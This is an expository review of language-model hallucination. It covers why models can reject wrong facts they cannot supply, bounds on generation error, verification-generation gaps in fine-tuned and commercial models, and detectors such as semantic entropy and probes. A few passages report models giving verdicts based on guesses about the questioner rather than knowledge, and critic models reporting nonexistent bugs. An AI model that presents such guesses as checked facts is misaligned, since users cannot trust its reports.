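# Correcting a Language Model's Errors When It Lacks the Knowledge to Fix Them

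## What it means to spot an error without knowing the right answer

A large language model can answer factual questions without documents or a search engine, but some of its answers are fluent and false, which researchers call hallucination. One popular remedy has the model check its own answer and rewrite whatever looks wrong. To flag a date as doubtful, the model needs only some sign that the date is a guess, but to correct it, the model needs the right date somewhere in its *parametric knowledge*. This is what the model can draw from its trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without documents or tools.

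In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The researchers did not ask the model to check its answer, but suppose a user asks whether 3 July is likely to be right. The model replies, correctly, that the date is probably wrong. The user then asks for the correct date, and the model offers 15 June, which is also wrong. The model can doubt its answer without knowing anything about Kalai, because at least two of three different dates for one birthday must be wrong.

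In a longer answer, someone first has to find the error. A long answer contains many *claims*, each a single checkable statement of fact. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) label each claim true, false or unknown against a stated reference, such as a database or an official record. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In one of their examples, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism.

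*Detection* is judging that a claim is wrong or unsupported. *Localization* is finding which claim in the answer is at fault. In this example it is the claim about the prize, since Murakami does write such novels. *Correction* is replacing the false claim with the right one, that Jon Fosse won. Deleting the sentence or answering "I don't know" may be the best choice, but neither counts as correction.

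A model that spots more errors does not necessarily fix more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured both abilities on 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school math questions. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and repaired 45. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions, yet repaired 43 when the prompt told it to check its work. Both models are old, and the detection score counts only wrong solutions, so a model that flagged every solution would have scored 100%. Still, Haiku fixed nearly three times as many errors as it flagged, so the ability to fix errors cannot simply be a by-product of the ability to flag them.

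Errors are easier to correct in math because a word problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) defines correction as going back to the faulty step and sampling another path from there. If a model doesn't know Kalai's birthday, sampling again only produces another guess.

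### Where a model's facts come from

A model learns most of its facts during *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training, which adjusts its weights to better predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. This objective doesn't mark any sentence as a fact, so the model learns that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is" in the same way that it learns spelling.

A language model learns some kinds of facts better than others. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes a system built for a contest in which models had to recall facts without documents or further training. One task was to name the city where a person died. Whether someone is alive is much more widely recorded than where they died, so Khalil and Mourad had the model generate 16 completions of a sentence about whether the person was alive. If the person was alive in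 all 16, the system returned no city. A model like this may know enough to reject the claim that a living novelist died in Vienna, even when it can't name the city where a dead novelist died.

Developers then put the model through *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Much of what it gains is the habit of answering on request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates this habit from knowledge of the facts. Models trained only on plain statements of new capital-city facts could produce the capitals on request about 1% of the time. Practice with the forms of request beforehand raised that figure substantially, even when the practice used wrong answers about other capitals. Since the practice could not have supplied the new capitals, it taught the models how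 to retrieve them.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on answers that it writes itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model writes several outputs for each input and people rate them. A second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes the outputs that it scores highly more likely. This works well for tone, format and many kinds of reasoning, but it is a poor way to teach the model a new fact, such as a person's birthday. Training can only strengthen an answer that the model already sometimes produces, and a rater who does not know the date cannot tell whether the answer is right.

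*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that post-training leaves the store of facts largely in place. The researchers gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France." They copied internal activity from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one position at a time, and recorded how far each copy pushed the model's verdict from false toward true. This produced a map of where the model holds the relevant fact. For the Llama 3.1 8B family, the maps before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same. However, the statements were simple, and a stable map does not show that nothing was added. The post-trained models had also developed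 new internal representations of facts.

Post-training can make recall worse. Khalil and Mourad asked Google's Gemma 3 27B for the areas of 100 lakes and other places. The base model got 88 right. The instruction-tuned version got 59 through its chat interface and 58 with the same kind of sentence-completion prompt as the base model. Over 8 to 12 samples per place, the base model gave the right figure at least once for 95 places, and the tuned model for only 69. Tuning lowered the score of the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, by only eight points, so the loss seems to depend on the particular training run.

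A model may answer wrongly because its weights don't hold the fact in any retrievable form, which is *missing knowledge*, or because they hold it but the model fails to produce it when asked, which is *recall failure*. Both look the same from outside, so a dozen samples cannot establish Khalil and Mourad's conclusion that the tuned model forgot facts.

### Training a model on its own revisions

Some post-training methods have the model improve its own answers and then learn from the improvements. In the best-known early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They told the model to critique each reply against a written principle, then rewrite the reply in light of the critique. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing on 16 principles,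 and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten replies.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives an example in which a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique points out that this invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision advises against it for the same reasons. The model already had the facts it needed and could write a decent refusal, so it only had to be prompted for one.

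Two other details fit this reading. Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. With large models, skipping the critique made hardly any difference. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that nobody had told the model to avoid harm in its first reply, so a better first prompt could have produced a better first answer.

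So the method assumes that the model can supply a better answer when prompted. This is usually a fair assumption for manners and harmlessness. But if the same loop is applied to Kalai's birthday, the critique may correctly flag the date while the revision replaces it with another wrong one. Fine-tuning would then teach the new date as an example of a good answer. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify the missing information.

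### An early measurement of the gap

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, published earlier in 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a single model produces answers, judges them and criticizes them. They wanted models that could help people check work too difficult to check alone. They saw a reason for hope in an old intuition, "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them," much as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one.

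Saunders and colleagues mainly studied summarization. The model received a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and wrote a short answer. Human demonstrations covered more than 6,000 such questions on over 2,000 passages. Each model was jointly fine-tuned to write answers, give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer had flaws, write critiques that named a flaw, and revise answers. Because one model did all these jobs, whatever it had learned was in principle available to each of them, and a difference in performance is harder to attribute to separate training. The researchers repeated the comparison with five pre-trained models of differing ability. They also used four artificial tasks with exact answer keys: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, alphabetizing words and answering multiple-choice reading questions.

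To put everything on one scale, they measured each ability by the quality of the answers it led to:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two answers, and its own verdicts decide which one to keep.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person, or the answer key, judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the answer that comes off better stays.

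The gaps are the differences between these scores. If D exceeds G, the model's verdicts contain information that its first attempts did not use. On this scale, even a perfect judge choosing between two answers cannot exceed a 75% win rate against the first answer, because half the time it will pick the first answer itself, which counts as a tie, or half a win. For *N* answers, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

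Discrimination beat generation consistently, and so did critique, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summarization and the logic task, discrimination picked better answers than critique did, and on summarization the gap stayed about the same as models grew more capable. Critique did better on addition and reading questions. Saunders and colleagues took the summarization result as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques."

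That was an early measurement of what is now called the *generation-verification gap*, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. The team's own results show that the human ratings behind the summarization figures are not very reliable. Labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, while labelers who could see model-written critiques found them in 78%. The model's verdicts might also have relied on clues such as writing style, without the model recognizing the flaw itself.

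A more basic limit for missing facts is that the summarizing model had the passage in its input, so it already had the material for the correction. In one example, the passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve," but the model's answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique objects that the answer should mention a video game, and the revision adds Minecraft. The two-answer measure also could not have registered the birthday problem. If a perfect judge is given two wrong dates, 3 July and 15 June, it will reject both, but one of them still goes forward and the score does not change.

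Kamoi and colleagues later concluded from the experiments available by 2024 that the original intuition held only for tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. By then, in OpenAI's follow-up work, McAleese and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train models to critique computer code. These critics caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist.

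### What to do with a flagged claim

Several responses are possible when a model flags an error in its own answer. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a philosophical paper on agents that keep conclusions they judge unjustified, Agolli (2026) argues that a negative self-assessment can call for checking, qualifying or delaying a conclusion without settling that it must be dropped. The response that takes the least work is to think again, which adds no information and so can at best bring out something the weights already hold. The model can also abstain, by dropping the claim or answering that it does not know, which removes the falsehood but leaves the question open. Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the model's input. In the experiments of *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), relevant outside information often filled a gap that reconsidering did not reliably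 fill. The most invasive option is knowledge injection, which changes the weights so that the model holds the fact from then on. Fine-tuning, a small computed edit to the weights, or training on synthetic documents can do this. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports using synthetic documents to teach a model the specific facts of a chosen body of text.

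## Why a model can reject a wrong fact it cannot replace

Rejecting a wrong birthday takes far less information than naming the right one. A *bit* is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone who has no idea when Adam Tauman Kalai was born has 365 dates to choose from, ignoring leap years. If all of them are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Learning that 3 July is wrong leaves 364 dates and provides only log₂(365/364), or about 0.004 bits. Ruling out all three of the dates DeepSeek-V3 gave provides about 0.012 bits.

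A model that knows nothing about Kalai can still doubt that Kalai's birthday is 3 July, but a little knowledge lets it reject the date more firmly. Suppose it knows only that the birthday is in autumn. That gives it about 2 bits of information and rules out 3 July, 15 June and 1 January for certain. But about 91 autumn dates remain, and a guess among them will be right about 1% of the time. To identify the exact date, the model needs another 6.5 bits from some other source.

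How much harder it is to replace a wrong fact than to reject it depends on the number of possible answers. If the question is whether a person is alive, there are only two, so a model that rejects one can replace it with the other.

### How much memory a check needs

A checker that doubts every date is useless. To be useful it must also accept the true ones, so the weights have to hold something about each person. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the least that they must hold. They assume that true claims follow no pattern and are scattered among a far larger number of plausible false ones. If a checker accepts a share *a* of the true claims and a share *b* of the false ones, the minimum memory per true claim, in bits, is

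*a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

In an experiment described below, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true basketball scores and 12% of false ones. By the formula, checking a date with those acceptance rates takes about 1.8 bits, while naming it takes 8.5. So a model with limited memory for birthdays could store enough information to check them fairly well, but far too little to name them reliably.

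The formula gives the minimum memory needed under ideal storage, and real training can come fairly close to it. Guo and Li fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to tell 10,000 real book numbers or random 13-digit IDs from false ones. The model used 14% to 22% more memory than the minimum for the error rates it reached.

Guo and Li's theory also predicts which mistakes a checker will make when it gives a confidence score instead of a yes or no. Under a standard training penalty, the most memory-efficient checker gives the same high score to every true claim and to a fraction of the false ones. With *m* bits per fact, that fraction is 2^(−*m*), which is a quarter at 2 bits and about one in 360 at 8.5 bits. Raising the score required for acceptance can't exclude these false claims without excluding the true ones too. Small networks that Guo and Li trained on 15,145 random strings behaved roughly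 this way, scoring some false strings as high as the true ones.

A fact can be missing from the weights even if it was in the training text. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats limited memory as a source of factual error separate from gaps in the training text.

### The link between generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues proved a relation between how often a model generates errors and how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid. A version of this work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

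Take a finite set of plausible statements, and call the valid ones *V* and the errors *E*. Now build a test in which half the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes is error-free, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model would generate it with probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. The *judging error* is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The *generation error* is the probability that the model, when it writes, produces a statement from *E*. Then:

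generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is 1/364, not counting answers such as "I don't know." The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output fall above the threshold.

The bound relies on the test being half true statements and half errors, so twice the judging error equals the share of true statements below the threshold plus the share of errors above it.

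- **Errors above the threshold.** Each has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. If a tenth of all errors are up there, the model must generate them at least a tenth of the time.
- **True text below the threshold.** If a tenth of the true text is down there, so is about a tenth of the model's own output, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors.

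Adding the two parts gives the bound. We can check it with a model that had no birthdays in its training data and spreads its probability evenly over all dates. Every statement falls below the threshold, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong on half the test. The bound puts the generation error at 99.7% or more, which matches the actual failure rate of blind guessing.

The theorem sets only a minimum on the generator's error rate. If the judge is wrong on 16% of the test, the generator must be wrong at least about 32% of the time, but it could also be wrong 50% or 90% of the time. A model can therefore judge well and still generate badly. The judge is a threshold on the model's probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show how well a chatbot will answer the question "Is this date right?"

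The bound is informative only when δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model puts too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes δ toward zero. Post-training can increase δ again. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know," makes no errors.

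### Facts that the training text gives once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow rules, from arbitrary facts, which don't. For example, 572 < 120,523 is systematic, while a person's birthday is arbitrary because a million other people's birthdays don't help predict it.

Kalai and Vempala used a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from a model's training text. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave.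 A calibrated model imitates the source, so it makes statements about those people at about the same rate, and it has to guess their dates.

The best-known result of Kalai and colleagues is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others the model has never seen. The model won't necessarily get the ones that appear once wrong, since it may have memorized all of them.

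Their full theorem, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, subtracts three corrections from the once-only share *s*. With at least 99% probability over the random facts and training examples,

generation error ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

for birthdays, where *N* is the number of training examples. The term with *N* allows for sampling luck. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate comes close to *s*, so the floor cannot be much higher.

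The result explains why models rarely get country capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations in which making the training text more novel raised hallucination, as predicted. However, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the exact relation varied a lot with the model and the data, so the share of facts that appear only once can't precisely predict the hallucination rate. The same study reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model to favor facts it had learned well.

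### A test that found almost no gap

None of this shows that real models check facts better than they produce them. An early test suggested that they don't. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*_g)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, and *J*(*f*) is their average accuracy. A model *g*, which can be *f* itself, gives each answer a score, *û*_g. The function *w* turns each score into a decision to keep or discard the answer, and *f*[*w*(*û*_g)] stands for the answers that are kept. The gap is the average accuracy gained by filtering.

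The researchers applied this to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question from base models, which have had no post-training. The same model scored each answer by the probability it gave to the label "Correct" rather than "Incorrect." For four Qwen-2 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy before filtering ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. Filtering raised accuracy by at most 0.79 percentage points, and it slightly lowered accuracy in some cases. On grade-school math, similar filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points.

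Song and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking the answer adds little because it uses the same knowledge.

Like the two-answer test of Saunders and colleagues, though, their measure can miss knowledge that only helps a model reject answers. Filtering can help only when the 128 answers to a question include both right and wrong ones. If 10% of the answers to a question were right, a checker that accepted 80% of right answers and rejected 88% of wrong ones would raise the share of right answers among those it accepted to 43%. The near-zero gaps could mean that few questions had such a mixture of answers, or that the models could not tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

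### Learned first and lost last

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, came to a different conclusion by controlling which facts the models saw. They invented 150 facts, including one that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned models from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes each, from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only these plain sentences. They tested whether a model could name the cure, accept Hoibalbali when asked if it was the cure, and reject a wrong cure.

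The experiment followed the facts through three phases:

- **Acquisition.** The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell steadily and gave no sign of when the gap opened or closed.
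- **Continual learning.** The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher point. Larger models kept more of it, as did models that had trained longer on the invented facts.
- **Updating.** Finally, starting from models that had learned the original facts, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost never gave the old one. Yet when asked about the old answer, they still accepted it as correct, along with the new one.

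Davidson and colleagues call this last outcome a "multi-verse" state. Their explanation is that the new training data contained no statement that the old answer was false. After such training, a model may give the right answer when asked but still confirm the wrong one when a user suggests it.

Verification may come first partly because it can succeed with a weaker memory. An association between "Hoibalbali" and "Blue Striped Axzazari" is enough for a model to accept the pair, but to name the drug, the model must produce an unfamiliar word piece by piece. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between recognizing a name in a list and recalling it unaided. The models' accuracy on questions such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria stayed close to its level before training, so they were not simply accepting the drug's name wherever it appeared.

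The setting was still artificial because the researchers added the facts after pre-training, in short, clear sentences, while models learn most facts from messier text.

### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, so they chose real facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made the false versions by altering the true ones slightly, for instance by changing an NBA score by 1 to 10 points. The table averages results over the three kinds of fact, with the models at a low reasoning setting.

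| Model | Produces the fact | Accepts the true version | Rejects a false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Random guessing would accept half the true versions and reject half the false ones in these columns, but it would almost never produce the correct closing price. GPT 5.4 Nano does worse than random guessing at checking, so the difference between its checking and producing scores isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. GPT 5.4 and the Gemini models check clearly better than chance.

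Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium barely changed how often the models produced the correct number, which stayed at about 45% for GPT 5.4 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false claims. Its acceptance of true claims rose from 82% to 90%, while its rejection of false ones fell from 64% to 61%. In GPT 5.4 Mini, rejection of false claims fell from 54% to 43%.

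Some of the verdicts also relied more on guesses about the questioner than on knowledge of the facts. When asked about a lottery draw from August 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it had no database to consult, and accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up as a test. A test that only counts correct verdicts can't distinguish these guesses from memory of the draw.

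Davidson and colleagues also looked for the effect of updates, using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart. Both model families were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a nearby week than at rejecting a random top-ten song, and they were worst when the weeks were adjacent. This resembles how old answers persisted in the smaller models. But imprecise memory for dates would produce the same pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash confused later weeks with the right one about as often as it did earlier weeks.

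### How exposure could reconcile the two studies

Davidson and colleagues explain Song and colleagues' result by *exposure*, meaning how often and how clearly the training text states a fact. With too little exposure, a model can neither produce the fact nor check it. With somewhat more, it can check the fact but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. The gap between checking and producing appears only in this middle range. Among the real-world facts, older events tended to fall in the first two ranges and recent ones in the third. Stock prices, which the web covers heavily, reached the third range for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

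On this account, Natural Questions shows no gap because the training data covers its facts so well that the models have learned both to check them and to supply them. This explanation is incomplete, since even the largest Qwen-2 model got 58.5% of its answers wrong. For the account to hold, the training data would have to cover the facts behind most of those errors too thinly for the model even to check them. This is possible, but neither study measured how often the Qwen-2 models had seen each fact.

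Song and colleagues had a model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model answers from other sources. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they may be harder to reject than an altered score. A fair comparison would use both measures on the same model, with facts whose exposure is known.

### From two candidates to 365

Davidson and colleagues give an example of how useful a check can be. Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted true scores 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time, each give or take 5 to 7 points. If they ask the model about both scores, and its two verdicts are independent, there are four possible outcomes:

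- It accepts only Alice's score: 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%.
- It accepts only Bob's: 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%.
- It accepts both: 0.80 × 0.12, or about 10%.
- It accepts neither: 0.20 × 0.88, or about 18%.

When the model accepts exactly one of the two scores, it is the right one about 97% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody has proposed an answer, and the model must find a birthday by checking all 365 dates at the same error rates. It will accept the true date 80% of the time, and it will also accept about 44 of the 364 wrong dates (12%). Picking at random from the dates it accepts is almost seven times as accurate as a blind guess, but it is still right only about 2% of the time.

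| Candidates, one of them right | Wrong ones accepted, on average | Chance that a random accepted candidate is right | Chance for a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 91% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 51% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.9 | 13% | 2% |
| 365 | 44 | 2% | 0.3% |

The checker is the same in every row, but the number of wrong candidates it might accept changes. For an accepted date to be right even half the time, the model would have to reject about 99.7% of the wrong dates instead of 88%.

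The calculation assumes that every date starts out equally likely, that the model is equally likely to accept each wrong date, and that its verdicts are independent. It also applies error rates from basketball scores to birthdays. None of these assumptions would hold for real verdicts. A model that knew the season of the birthday would reject most of the year together, leaving fewer dates to choose from. The model might also be more confident in some accepted dates than in others, and picking the one with the highest confidence could beat picking at random, although under Guo and Li's theory some wrong claims will score as high as the true one.

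A model that could check answers perfectly could find anyone's birthday by checking every date in the calendar. Kalai and colleagues' chatbots also got the title of someone's dissertation wrong. Possible titles can't be listed like dates, so the model would have to come up with the right one before it could accept it.

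## Flagging errors, and what happens when a model revises with no new information

Before a model can revise a wrong claim, something has to flag it. Developers can ask the model how likely the claim is to be true, compare several answers to the same question, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Each method produces an error score, and developers choose how high the score must be to flag a claim.

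Researchers usually compare these methods by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUC of 50%, and perfect ones give 100%. AUC doesn't show how many flags will be false, because that also depends on how common errors are.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any chatbot and adds only one short reply. The developer can also ask the model to judge its own answer, then read the probability it gives to the word "False." This is much like the scoring in Song and colleagues' test, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

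*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same model answers for every method. On question answering, the model's stated confidence reached an AUC of 62% to 68%, depending on the model. The probability the model assigned to "False" did better, at 68% to 77%.

Neither version can catch an error that the model accepts as correct. For example, after Davidson and colleagues updated their invented facts, the models still accepted the old answers as correct, so asking them would not have flagged those answers. Asking also produces false alarms. In the same researchers' tests on real facts, GPT 5.4 failed to accept 18% of true claims.

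### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Semantic entropy* turns this disagreement into a number. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model the same question *K* times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Have a second model compare the answers, and group together those that imply each other. "Born on 3 July" and "The birthday is July 3rd" go into the same group.
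3. Find the share *p* of the answers that falls in each group, and add up −*p* log *p* over all the groups.

With logarithms to base 2, DeepSeek-V3's three different dates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If nine out of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if all ten agree, it is zero. Grouping answers by meaning keeps rewording from being mistaken for doubt.

Flagging errors in a long answer requires a score for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) runs the prompt 25 times and has a second model judge whether each new answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy over those three verdicts. A claim therefore looks reliable even if all 25 answers contradict it, because identical verdicts give an entropy of zero.

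Repeated sampling takes the most computation, since ten samples need about ten times as much as one answer, even before they are compared. The extra computation doesn't always improve detection. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy with five samples per question reached an AUC of only 59% to 66% on question answering. A score based on the probability the model assigned to the words of a single answer needed much less computation and did better on all four models.

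Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model repeats across samples. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B on a reading-comprehension dataset. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their entropy was zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes semantic entropy as detecting only a subset of hallucinations, called confabulations.

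### Reading internal activity with a probe

As a model writes each *token*, a word or piece of a word, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the token belongs to an error. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from **w**, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total to a probability between 0 and 1.

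In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date and label it as supported or not. The training data for the main probes included about 25,000 labeled samples.

Once trained, a linear probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model already computes the activations. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it reached an AUC of 87%, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUC to 90%. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the supported items, this stronger probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones. Obeso and colleagues considered that too unreliable for real-world deployment.

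Errors in the labels limit how much these figures can show. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Probes trained to spot made-up names can also miss false claims that link real ones, such as "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature." A probe can flag an error even when the model gives the same answer every time, but a falsehood that the model learned as firmly as a fact may produce activations like those for a fact.

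A probe can flag errors in one model's text by reading the activations of another model. Obeso and colleagues passed one model's answers through another model and its probe, and AUC usually dropped by only 2 to 4 percentage points. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models reading it did not know some of the facts.

The table gives AUC on question answering from OpenHalDet. The probe in the last row is a supervised one called SAPLMA.

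| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68.5% | 63.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Probability of "False" | 71.6% | 68.5% | 76.9% | 73.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| Supervised probe | 81.0% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labeled examples from the same datasets. Some of the datasets also include a passage to read, so the scores don't only reflect memory for facts. On short trivia questions, where a model must rely on memory, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUC of 81% to 91% for semantic entropy.

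A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false flags. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports AUCs of 83% to 96% for linear probes on four datasets, but on three of them only 12% to 40% of the flags were correct. The paper gives identical figures for AUC and accuracy, so one set is probably wrong. But when errors are rare, the share of correct flags is usually low.

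### Telling the model to try again

The simplest way to use a flag is to have the model reconsider its answer. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no documents, tools or outside feedback.

Early papers reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged those results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). In their test, GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 grade-school math problems. After it reviewed all its answers, 183 were right. When the researchers used the answer key to pick out the wrong answers and had GPT-4 revise only those, the score rose to 195.

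*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works out what those totals imply. GPT-4 started with 9 wrong answers, so it can have fixed at most 9. To end up with 8 fewer right answers, it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. With the answer key, it could not make any right answers wrong, so it must have fixed exactly 4 of the 9.

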